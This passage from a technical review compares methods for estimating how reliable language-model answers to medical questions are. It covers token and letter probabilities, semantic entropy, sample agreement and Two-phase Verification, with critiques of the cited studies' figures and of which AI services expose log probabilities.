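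The figures in the paper's abstract and table differ slightly. The range for stated confidence is 0.52 to 0.68 in the abstract and 0.51 to 0.70 in the table. The lowest AUROC for letter probability is 0.71 in the abstract, but GPT-3.5 Turbo has 0.70 in the table. These differences are far too small to affect the comparison.

More accurate models tended to have more informative letter probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that stronger models have more robust internal representations of medical knowledge, which also make gaps in that knowledge clearer. Memorization could contribute too. MedQA has been public since 2020, and a model that had seen a question in training would probably give the right letter a probability close to 1. That would raise the AUROC without showing that the score works on new patients.

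The best cut-offs were between 91% and 100%. Each model's best cut-off was the one that maximized the share of right answers above it minus the share of wrong answers above it. GPT-4o's cut-off rounds to 100%, so an answer with a letter probability of 97% falls in the doubtful group, where only about two-thirds of the answers were right. That group held about 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 87% of its errors, calculated from the reported rates. With stated confidence and its own best cut-off, a reviewer would have to check about 38% of the answers to catch 74% of the errors. Both methods would probably do a little worse on new questions, because the cut-offs appear to have been chosen and tested on the same questions.

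Some errors had high letter probabilities. The share of wrong answers above the cut-off was 13% for GPT-4o and 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that has learned something false can assign it as high a probability as a fact, and no cut-off on this score will catch that kind of error.

Letter probabilities were also overconfident when read as the chance of being correct. Gemma 2-9b's had an AUROC of 0.74 but a Brier score of 0.35. The model got about 60% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 60% would have scored better, at 0.24. GPT-4o's letter probabilities had a Brier score of 0.09, barely better than the 0.10 of its stated confidence or of a constant 89%. Every model had a lower Brier score with letter probabilities than with stated confidence, but some of the larger models had less calibration error with stated confidence.

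### Other exams, languages and prompts

Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the comparison on 2,797 English questions from MedMCQA, 1,079 French exam questions, and two Chinese-language sets, with 2,808 questions from Taiwan and 3,413 from mainland China. Letter probability remained the better score throughout, but on the mainland set its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. Phi-3-Mini's advantage over guessing was about 70% smaller than on the American questions, so the paper understates the drop when it calls this performance "slightly lower".

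According to the paper, the likely cause is that these models saw little Chinese text in training. If so, letter probability may be least useful where a model knows least and makes the most mistakes. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own machines in a language other than English would need to test letter probability on its own questions first.

Changes to the prompt mattered less. Telling the model that it was a medical expert, or asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, made little difference to the letter probability's AUROC. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised it from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1-8b, but did not significantly help the other models. Entropy did about as well as letter probability; both had an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o.

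The study also found no significant difference between questions on basic science and clinical knowledge, but the numbers behind that finding contain an error. For GPT-4, the paper gives an AUROC of 0.80 with a confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.85, which excludes 0.80. The figures for other models have the same problem.

All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and their results may not hold for newer ones. In the GPT-6 Sol comparison described earlier, the ranking was reversed, and stated probabilities did better than token probabilities. One plausible reason is that stated confidence may have improved. Another is that instruction tuning can push token probabilities so close to 0 or 100% that they no longer distinguish a firm answer from a shaky one.

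### Why free text is harder

Scoring more of the text can make the result worse, even on exam questions. Bentegeac and colleagues also computed perplexity over each model's entire reply, which performed worse than letter probability for every model. For Llama 3.1-70b, the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77. The reply contained a fixed sentence, the letter and the confidence rating, so if a model's probability was split between 90 and 95 for the rating, that uncertainty counted as doubt about the medical answer.

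A free-text diagnosis has no single token whose probability can be read as the model's confidence. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", a poisoning by drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The model wrote the name as five tokens, "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". It was very unsure about "Ant", but the remaining tokens mostly just completed the spelling. The mean probability of the five tokens was 0.754, which looks like fair confidence.

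The following probabilities are invented, but they have the same mean:

| Token | Ant | ich | olin | ergic | toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The sequence likelihood of these tokens is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.75, or about 0.07. The lowest probability is 0.10, the highest is 0.99, and the arithmetic mean is about 0.75. The perplexity is about 1.7, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.59. The confidence calculated from these five probabilities can be 7%, 10%, 59%, 75% or 99%, depending on the formula.

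Averaging token probabilities inflates confidence in long names whose later tokens are predictable. If the last four tokens of a five-token name are certain, the mean cannot fall below 0.80, however unlikely the first token was. If a diagnosis takes only one token, as "flu" might, and that token has a probability of 0.10, the mean is also 0.10. Medicine has many long names made of predictable pieces, so this matters more there than in everyday questions with short answers.

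Sequence likelihood avoids this fault but penalizes longer answers, even when the extra detail is correct. The low probability of "Ant" is also ambiguous. The other 90% may have gone to different diseases, which would indicate real doubt about the diagnosis, or to "The", "Acute" or the start of another name for the same poisoning. The minimum token probability has the same weakness.

Some token scores are designed to reduce the influence of spelling. Pointwise mutual information compares each token's probability with and without the patient's case in the prompt. "Ich" is probable after "Ant" either way, so it adds almost nothing to the score. TokenSAR removes each token in turn, measures how much the answer's meaning changes, and gives more weight to the tokens whose removal changes it most. Claim conditional probability takes the other tokens the model might have written at each position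 and uses a second model to check whether they would contradict the answer or only reword it.

These corrections have not made token scores reliable. Ren and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on open-ended diagnosis, with varying amounts of information about each patient. They list pointwise mutual information as the best token score on 171 DDXPlus cases, with an AUROC of 0.593, and a variant of it as the best on 231 doctor–patient dialogues, with 0.560. (The paper's text calls the plain mean excellent on DDXPlus, which seems inconsistent with that list.) Average token entropy, a simpler score, had an AUROC of 0.766 on 181 MedQA questions with the options removed, but 0.501 on DDXPlus, which is no better than guessing. Testing it only on MedQA would not have revealed this failure.

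### The probability of a word and the probability of a disease

In an exam, a confidence score should show how likely the chosen answer is to match the key. Physicians often need a different number, the chance that a patient has a particular disease. A patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia may need very different care from one with a 90% chance. Even a perfect model would often have to report a probability between 0% and 100%, because the available findings can neither confirm the disease nor rule it out.

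Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether token probabilities could be used to estimate a patient's probability of having a disease. They used hospital records from 660 patients in the United States. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, whether the patient had each condition, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. They rescaled the scores of the two letters to add up to one and used the rescaled score for "A" as the probability of disease.

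The average AUROC was 0.499, the same as guessing. The computed probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337 whatever the patient's condition, and the small differences between them did not help identify who was ill. The narrow range alone does not explain the low AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities.

For sepsis, the letter method still had a low expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07 with both models. A conventional classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on the same records had an ECE of 0.09, although it was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. The letter method looked well calibrated because its near-constant output of about 0.33 happened to be fairly close to the 43% of patients who had sepsis. For heart failure, which was much rarer, its ECE rose to 0.21 with Mistral and 0.25 with Llama.

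Asking the models for a percentage worked no better, with an average AUROC of 0.509. The percentages were also unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the ECE of Llama's stated percentages for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, so Llama's typical percentage must have dropped from around 90% to about 10%.

The paper's explanation is that a language model learns which words tend to follow other words, while the chance of disease depends on how common the disease is and how often patients with it have these findings. A probability of 0.33 for "A" is a prediction about text. It would equal the patient's risk only if the model had learned to match its answers to outcomes in similar patients, and ordinary training on text does not guarantee that.

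The test was hard for the language models because they saw mostly raw measurements, with no description of symptoms or history, and had no examples to learn from, whereas the classifier trained on hundreds of patients from the same hospital. A second classifier, trained on the models' internal representations of the text, did nearly as well on sepsis as the one trained on the raw data. The representations had therefore retained the relevant information, but the probabilities of "A" and "B" did not reflect it. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a high AUROC on exam questions is no evidence that a letter's probability can be used to estimate a patient's risk.

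### Which services release token probabilities

Access to token probabilities has narrowed since Bentegeac and colleagues ran their tests. They got letter probabilities for GPT-4o directly from OpenAI, but had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither offered them at the time.

In late 2026, OpenAI provides log probabilities for some of its GPT-6 models, but only with reasoning turned off. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's developer guide, says to remove log probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot, so they never return token probabilities. A hospital that uses OpenAI's models for difficult cases may have to choose between better reasoning and token probabilities.

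Anthropic lets developers use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the setting for log probabilities as "Ignored", so a request for them returns none and gives no error.

Google announced log probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but later withdrew them in newer models. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. According to the reply, this was intended and applied to all version 3 models. The older models that still return log probabilities may not be available much longer, since Google announced upcoming deprecations affecting the Gemini 2.5 family on 1 December 2026 (Releasebot, 2026, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*).

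A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines avoids these restrictions. It can read the probability of every token, including the options the model did not choose, without sending patient records outside the hospital. It can also keep the same version for years, so a cut-off tested on its own cases won't stop working because a provider changed the model or removed a setting.

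## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

Sample consistency and semantic entropy do not require token probabilities. Both assume that a model's answers to a repeated question will stay the same if it has learned the subject and vary if it has not.

### From ten answers to one score

The first step is to ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) computes the score from ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1. It treats an eleventh answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1, as the model's actual reply and grades only that one.

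The second step is to group the answers by meaning. For multiple-choice questions, this only means sorting them by letter. For free text, a program checks whether each of two answers entails the other, meaning that if one is true, the other must be true. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives a prompt that asks GPT-3.5 to label the relation between two possible answers as "entailment, contradiction, or neutral". Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. This is a strict test for medical answers. "Chlamydial urethritis" entails "chlamydia infection", but not the reverse, because chlamydia can also infect other parts of the body.

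The last step is to count the answers in each group and compute the score. Sample consistency is the share of answers in the largest group. For semantic entropy, *HalluScan* (2026) gives this formula for K answers that fall into M groups:

p_k = n_k / K

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, and the sum runs over all M groups. This is the same Shannon entropy as for option letters, but it uses each group's share of the sampled answers in place of token probabilities.

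Suppose a model answers the open-ended version of the chlamydia question ten times, with seven answers of chlamydia, two of gonorrhoea and one of syphilis. Sample consistency is 70%. The entropy is

H = −(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. *HalluScan* divides the result by ln K, the highest value that K answers can produce, to get a score between 0 and 1. For these ten answers that score is 0.80 / 2.30, or 0.35.

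Now suppose the model gives the same wrong answer, syphilis, all ten times. There is one group with a share of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 and the sample consistency is 100%. These are the most confident scores possible.

| How ten answers split | Sample consistency | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
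| All different | 10% | 2.30 |

Sample consistency is the same for all three splits with a 70% majority, but their entropy differs. Both scores depend on grouping the answers correctly. If the program separates the seven chlamydia answers into groups of four and three because they are worded differently, sample consistency falls from 70% to 40% and entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.28.

Ten answers also give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives a particular answer. If a model answers chlamydia 70% of the time, about 30% of ten-answer samples will include that answer five times or fewer, or nine times or more.

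Another version of semantic entropy weights each meaning by the token probabilities of its answers instead of by the number of answers. Researchers call the version that counts answers "discrete".

### Four models on open-ended cases

Savage, Wang and colleagues compared agreement among sampled answers, stated confidence and token probabilities as measures of uncertainty on questions without answer options. Their paper, *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* in 2025, but the four models they tested are older: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

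The researchers used 418 MedQA questions from the later steps of the American medical licensing exam, with the answer options removed. They added 200 recent case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), with the expert's diagnosis as the correct answer, and 105 questions that two of them wrote at Stanford, inspired by difficult hospital cases. About 60% of all the questions asked for a diagnosis and the rest for a treatment. Two physicians graded each answer independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed 93% of the time, so the grades are more dependable than in most studies of free text.

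Savage and colleagues had each model answer every question 15 times, because earlier research had found little benefit from more samples. They measured agreement in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 identified the most common answer and counted how many of the 15 matched it. The second used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The final answer was the one whose embedding was closest to the average of all 15, and the confidence score was the similarity among the embeddings.

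Embedding similarity discriminated best, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79, and GPT-4's counts came second with 0.66 to 0.74. Those ranges seem to cover only the diagnosis questions. The table shows the AUROC of the best agreement score for each model on both kinds of question, and the models' average accuracy.

| Model | Right, NEJM | Right, MedQA | Right, Stanford | AUROC, diagnosis | AUROC, treatment |
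|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 23% | 49% | 51% | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 69% | 62% | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 | 14% | 22% | 21% | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 26% | 48% | 55% | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Agreement was the best kind of score in six of the eight comparisons. The exceptions were Llama 3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence did better, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probabilities did better. Llama 2 was the only model for which agreement showed no statistically significant link with correctness when the researchers combined the diagnosis and treatment questions.

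The second-best method depended on the model's generation. In GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, token probabilities separated right from wrong diagnoses and treatments better than stated confidence did. In GPT-4 and Llama 3, and later in GPT-6 Sol, stated confidence did better. The GPT-4 result conflicts with the nine-model exam comparison, in which letter probabilities clearly beat stated confidence, including for GPT-4. The difference in answer format probably explains much of the conflict, since Savage and colleagues had to average the token probabilities of a free-text answer or take the lowest one.

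Embedding similarity was badly calibrated. Its values fell between 0.8 and 1.0 whether or not the answers agreed on the diagnosis, so a physician who read 0.85 as an 85% chance of being right would often be misled. GPT-4's counts were spread over more of the scale and tracked accuracy much better. Savage and colleagues therefore recommend embeddings only to users with enough graded cases to recalibrate the scores, and GPT-4's counts to everyone else. They checked calibration only for diagnosis, and only for scores with an AUROC above 0.7. Token probabilities from GPT-3.5 and stated confidence from GPT-4 also met that threshold. The token probabilities were about as well calibrated as the counts, while the stated confidence was worse calibrated than the counts but better than the embeddings.

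Nearly every score did worse on treatment questions than on diagnosis questions. Savage and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more text about diagnosis, or that treatment questions may be harder to score because several options are partly correct and only one is best. The second explanation would directly affect agreement, because a model that alternates between two antibiotics would be scored as uncertain even if either would cure the patient.

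A third possible explanation is the mix of questions. The diagnosis results seem to pool all three sets, and the models did far worse on the NEJM cases than on the other two. By a rough calculation from the reported accuracies, a score that only separated NEJM cases from the rest would have had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.68 on the pooled diagnosis questions, depending on the model. The treatment questions came only from MedQA and the Stanford cases, which were about equally hard, so separating the sets would not have helped there. Some of the gap between diagnosis and treatment may therefore reflect the test sets, and the AUROCs for diagnosis may overstate how well agreement works among cases of similar difficulty.

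### Semantic entropy in obstetrics and gynaecology

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, ran a larger test of semantic entropy on one model, GPT-4o. They took 1,644 questions from the membership exams of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and reworded them as short-answer questions. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o had probably not seen them in training. The model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1 and got about half of them right.

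Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The discrete version, which needs no token probabilities, scored 0.75, so a hospital would lose little by using a service that doesn't provide them. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 and perplexity 0.66 on Part One of the exam, which mostly tests knowledge. On Part Two, which mostly tests clinical reasoning, they scored 0.73 and 0.59. On answers longer than 60 characters, they scored 0.73 and 0.64.

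Lowering the temperature to 0.2 barely changed accuracy, but it reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy to 0.71 and that of discrete semantic entropy to 0.67, presumably because GPT-4o repeated itself more often whether it was right or wrong. Savage and colleagues saw no such effect, but they measured agreement only at temperatures of 0.5 and above.

Three specialists then reviewed 105 randomly chosen questions. The grouping was fully correct for only 30% of them, with all answers in each group meaning the same thing and no two groups sharing a meaning. The number of groups still predicted whether the most common answer was right. The specialists judged it right 90% of the time when all ten answers fell into one group, 11% of the time when there were two groups, and close to zero when there were more. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 against the specialists' grades.

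That figure probably overstates how well semantic entropy would work in clinical use. One reason is that Penny-Dimri and colleagues counted an answer as wrong when two or more groups tied for largest. Ties are most common when the answers are scattered, which is also when entropy is high, so the rule creates errors that semantic entropy then appears to detect. The specialists' other grades also suggest this. When the ten answers formed six or seven groups, the specialists judged none of the most common answers right but accepted half of the answers with the lowest perplexity.

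The rule probably also makes semantic entropy look better than it is in the main comparison. Penny-Dimri and colleagues tried four definitions of a correct answer and found no significant effect on its AUROC. But the definitions they describe differ in how many answers in the largest group must match the key, so this result doesn't show whether the treatment of ties matters. GPT-4o produced, grouped and graded the answers, so the uncertainty score and the grade may share a bias.

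Another oddity in the specialists' grades appears when all ten answers are in one group. The most common answer and the answer with the lowest perplexity should then mean the same thing, and GPT-4o marked 86% of each right. The specialists marked 90% of the most common answers right but only 57% of the lowest-perplexity answers, a difference the paper doesn't explain. Faulty grouping may account for part of it. I calculate from the reported percentages that there were only 21 such questions, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

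### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Results for newer models are mixed. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tests four models on 94 quiz cases with five options each. Each model answered every case 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Han, Shin and colleagues compared stated confidence with the most common answer's share and with entropy. They also built a hybrid, the Top Weighted Score, which multiplies each option's share by its average stated confidence and takes the highest result. If option A appears 12 times out of 20 with an average confidence of 80%, and option B appears 8 times with 90%, A scores 48% and B 36%, so the hybrid confidence is 48%.

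The first column of figures shows how often the majority answer was right, and the others show AUROCs.

| Model | Right | Stated (first answer) | Majority share | Entropy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

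Agreement had a much higher AUROC than stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro, about the same for GPT-5 and a slightly lower one for the other two models. With 94 cases, each AUROC could be off by about 0.1 in either direction, so agreement was clearly better only for Gemini. Averaging stated confidence over the 20 answers raised its AUROC for Gemini (to 0.66) but lowered it for Claude (to 0.64) and GPT-5 (to 0.66), which suggests that the first-answer results were partly due to chance.

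The hybrid beat both agreement scores for every model, but by no more than about 0.05. Han and colleagues designed it after seeing the data and warn that it may fit these cases better than new ones.

The hybrid was better calibrated because all four models were overconfident, and multiplying the majority share by a stated confidence below 100% can only lower it. GPT-5's ECE was 0.206 with the majority share and 0.098 with the hybrid, and Claude's fell from 0.304 to 0.192. Entropy, which Han and colleagues rescaled so that 1 means full agreement, may have been better calibrated than the majority share for the same reason, since it also tends to give lower numbers. For example, a split of 18 to 2 has a majority share of 90% and a rescaled entropy of about 80%. Han and colleagues suggest that entropy was better calibrated because it takes into account how the minority answers are spread, but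 that extra information hardly changed the AUROC.

Researchers can also combine repeated answers by majority vote. With ten answers, this raised Claude's accuracy from 49% to 55%. Gemini's accuracy fell from 74% with the first answer to 72% with a vote over 20, a difference of two cases. Han and colleagues suggest that Gemini's errors were systematic, so voting confirmed rather than corrected them.

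### When the same error keeps coming back

Agreement measures how much more likely a model is to give one answer than another, not how likely that answer is to be true. Ren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so a good model should vary its answers accordingly. But a model whose training data mentions flu far more often may answer "flu" every time.

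Suppose that 40% of patients who report only a fever have flu, and the model answers "flu" every time. It is right 40% of the time, but its sample consistency is 100% and its entropy is 0 for every patient. The consistency score overstates the model's accuracy by 60 percentage points, and it cannot separate patients with flu from patients with pneumonia because it is the same for both. Drawing 100 answers instead of ten would not help, because the extra answers would also be "flu". Ren and colleagues argue that medicine is especially prone to this problem because some diseases are so much more common than others, and the rare ones are often those a reviewer most needs to catch.

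An error can go undetected even if the model does not repeat it every time. If the model gives the same wrong answer with 95% probability, ten samples will all agree on that answer about 60% of the time.

Several studies have measured how often a model repeats the same error across samples. On MedQA, as described earlier, when eight answers agreed, they were wrong on about one in seven questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B answered a general reading question incorrectly, all ten samples were identical in about 12% of cases. The share of errors that entropy fails to detect is at least this large, because answers that differ only in wording also have an entropy of 0.

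The figures are worse for the answers a model is most confident in. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, in instruction-tuned models, over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten samples. Among answers to which the models gave a probability of at least 95%, agreement had an AUROC of 0.535 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. This is a hard test because nearly all such answers will agree, so their agreement scores will vary little. But the entropy of the models' token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732 on the same answers, so it carried some information about the errors that resampling missed.

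Medical questions can also be written to provoke this kind of error. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions designed to trigger what psychologists call the *Einstellung* effect, in which a familiar cue prompts a familiar solution even when it doesn't fit. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which in most exam questions would point to bleeding in the brain, but that diagnosis is impossible because this patient was born without a brain.

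Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and OpenAI's o1 got 48%. Each model answered every question 15 times, and the researchers computed confidence in two ways, from agreement among the answers and from entropy. The models were overconfident by both measures because they often repeated the same wrong answer. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still overconfident.

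The design probably exaggerates the agreement somewhat. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could and varied the question by changing the patient's age by up to ten days between runs. A model's answers are likely to vary little under these conditions, and the obstetrics results show that agreement is less informative at low temperatures. The models are also old by now, as the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025.

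Kim and colleagues looked separately at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently correct" on nine of them and "confidently incorrect" on eight, or 40%. "Confidently incorrect" means that at most four of the 15 answers to a question were right. The wrong answers could differ from one another, so some of the eight questions may have had high entropy, which a reviewer could have noticed. Semantic entropy would therefore have missed the error completely on at most 40% of the 20 questions.

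*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes pooling the answers of different models before voting or computing the entropy, so that other models can outvote one that keeps repeating an error. If one model always answers "flu" and two others answer "flu" half the time and "pneumonia" half the time, the pooled answers split two to one, and the entropy rises from 0 for the first model alone to 0.64. Pooling can't help if all the models learned the same error from similar text. Savage and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because running several models with the security that American health privacy law requires would cost too much for clinical use.

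Another remedy is to fine-tune the model. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* describes training that rewards varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, in the hope that the model will then give answers with different meanings when it is uncertain. A hospital could do this with an open model, or with a closed one if the provider offers suitable fine-tuning.

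### What the samples cost

Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. Han and colleagues recorded the average time and number of tokens per ultrasound case:

| Model | Time, 1 answer | Time, 10 answers | Tokens, 1 answer | Tokens, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 s | 59 s | 4,353 | 43,423 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 s | 288 s | 5,551 | 55,207 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 s | 544 s | 8,774 | 88,621 |
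| GPT-5 | 71 s | 948 s | 6,348 | 63,956 |

GPT-5 needed almost 16 minutes for ten answers, partly because a few requests took more than 500 seconds each. The times are totals, so sending the requests in parallel would shorten the wait but use the same number of tokens. Savage and colleagues consider sampling a poor choice for urgent or very frequent tasks.

Grouping free-text answers requires extra computation. If a program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, it makes nine comparisons for ten answers that all agree and 45 for ten that all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. A small model can do this with little computation, but Penny-Dimri and colleagues used GPT-4o.

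About ten samples seem to be enough. Han and colleagues found that discrimination and calibration were fairly stable from ten samples onward, although Gemini's majority share still improved a little between 10 and 15. The correlation between Gemini's majority share and its accuracy was 0.35 with five samples and about 0.5 with 15.

Better statistics can further reduce the number of answers needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that combines the sampled answers with prior assumptions about how answers are likely to vary. It matched the performance of other estimates while using 41% fewer answers on average, or about six instead of ten.

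## Checking answers with follow-up questions, reference texts and internal signals

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets the best possible agreement score. Some methods try to catch such errors by checking an answer's content instead of how often the model repeats it. They involve asking the model about its own claims, comparing the claims with a reference text, or using a program trained to recognize errors from signals inside a model.

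### Two-phase Verification

Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, introduced a method called Two-phase Verification. It needs no token probabilities and has five steps:

1. The model answers the question and explains its answer step by step.
2. For each step of the explanation, the model writes a question that tests the factual claim in it.
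3. The model answers each of these questions without seeing the explanation.
4. The model answers each question again, this time with the claim in the prompt.
5. A small language model, DeBERTa-large, checks whether the two answers entail each other. If they do not, the claim counts as inconsistent.

The uncertainty score is the share of inconsistent claims:

uncertainty = inconsistent claims / all claims in the explanation

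One example claim in the paper is that ringed sideroblasts are a characteristic feature of iron overload. Ringed sideroblasts are immature red blood cells with a ring of iron around the nucleus, and they usually indicate sideroblastic anaemia or a related bone marrow disorder. The follow-up question is "What condition are ringed sideroblasts typically indicative of?" If the model answers "sideroblastic anaemia" on its own but "iron overload" after reading the claim, the claim is inconsistent because neither answer entails the other. If the explanation has five claims and one other is also inconsistent, the uncertainty is 2/5, or 0.4.

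The method builds on Chain-of-Verification, which other researchers designed to help models correct their own false statements. In the version Wu and colleagues tested, the model also answers each follow-up question independently, but then judges whether its answer is consistent with the original claim. They say this judgement is unreliable because the model may misunderstand what "consistent" means, and because a correct independent answer can differ from the claim in scope or detail. Two answers to the same question should be easier to compare.

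Two-phase Verification can also miss errors. If the model has learned a false fact, it may give the same false answer both times. An answer can also be wrong even if every claim in its explanation is true. The invented reply that attributed the young man's symptoms to syphilis would have an uncertainty of 0/2, or 0.

### The 2024 benchmark

Wu and colleagues compared seven methods on three medical question sets, using the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, an open model. Four of the methods, including semantic entropy, measure uncertainty from five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Lexical similarity measures how much the answers' wording overlaps. Predictive entropy adds up the negative log probabilities of each answer's tokens and averages the totals, while length-normalized entropy first divides each total by the answer's length. The other three are checking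 methods. The simplest, Step Verification, prompts the model to check whether each sentence of its explanation is true.

The table shows AUROCs.

| Method | PubMedQA, 7B | MedQA, 7B | MedMCQA, 7B | PubMedQA, 13B | MedQA, 13B | MedMCQA, 13B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
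| Predictive entropy | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Step Verification | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Two-phase Verification | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Two-phase Verification had the highest mean AUROC and scored highest in three of the six comparisons, but its mean of 0.59 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the 7B model, it came third on average, slightly behind length-normalized entropy and Chain-of-Verification. The paper gives no confidence intervals. Even with all 1,273 MedQA test questions, an AUROC near 0.5 could be off by about 0.035 either way, so many of the differences in the table may be due to chance.

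The models were also weak. The 7B model answered 65% of the PubMedQA questions correctly, but only 34% of MedMCQA and 30% of MedQA, both of which have a guessing rate of 25%. When a model guesses on most questions, many of its right answers are luck, and no uncertainty score can distinguish them from wrong guesses. The sampling methods were also at a disadvantage, because the obstetrics study drew ten answers instead of five and found that semantic entropy works better at a temperature of 1 than at lower temperatures.

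Four of the seven methods had worse average scores with the 13B model than with the 7B one, which hardly supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models tend to give better uncertainty estimates. Two-phase Verification improved from 0.57 to 0.61. Lexical similarity gained slightly more, from 0.47 to 0.52, but only reached the level of guessing. Two sizes of one model family are also too few to establish a trend.

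The benchmark is best read as an early result about weak models, not as evidence that uncertainty methods fail in medicine generally. Savage and colleagues measured much higher AUROCs for agreement when they tested mostly larger models. But the benchmark does show a practical problem with follow-up questions, since a model with little medical knowledge cannot check its own claims well. Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by retrieving passages from sources such as Wikipedia, but the passages were rarely relevant enough.

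### Judging whether an answer is false

A hospital can also ask a language model whether a finished answer is true. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models make this judgment, using 10,000 PubMedQA questions that each have a true answer and a false one.

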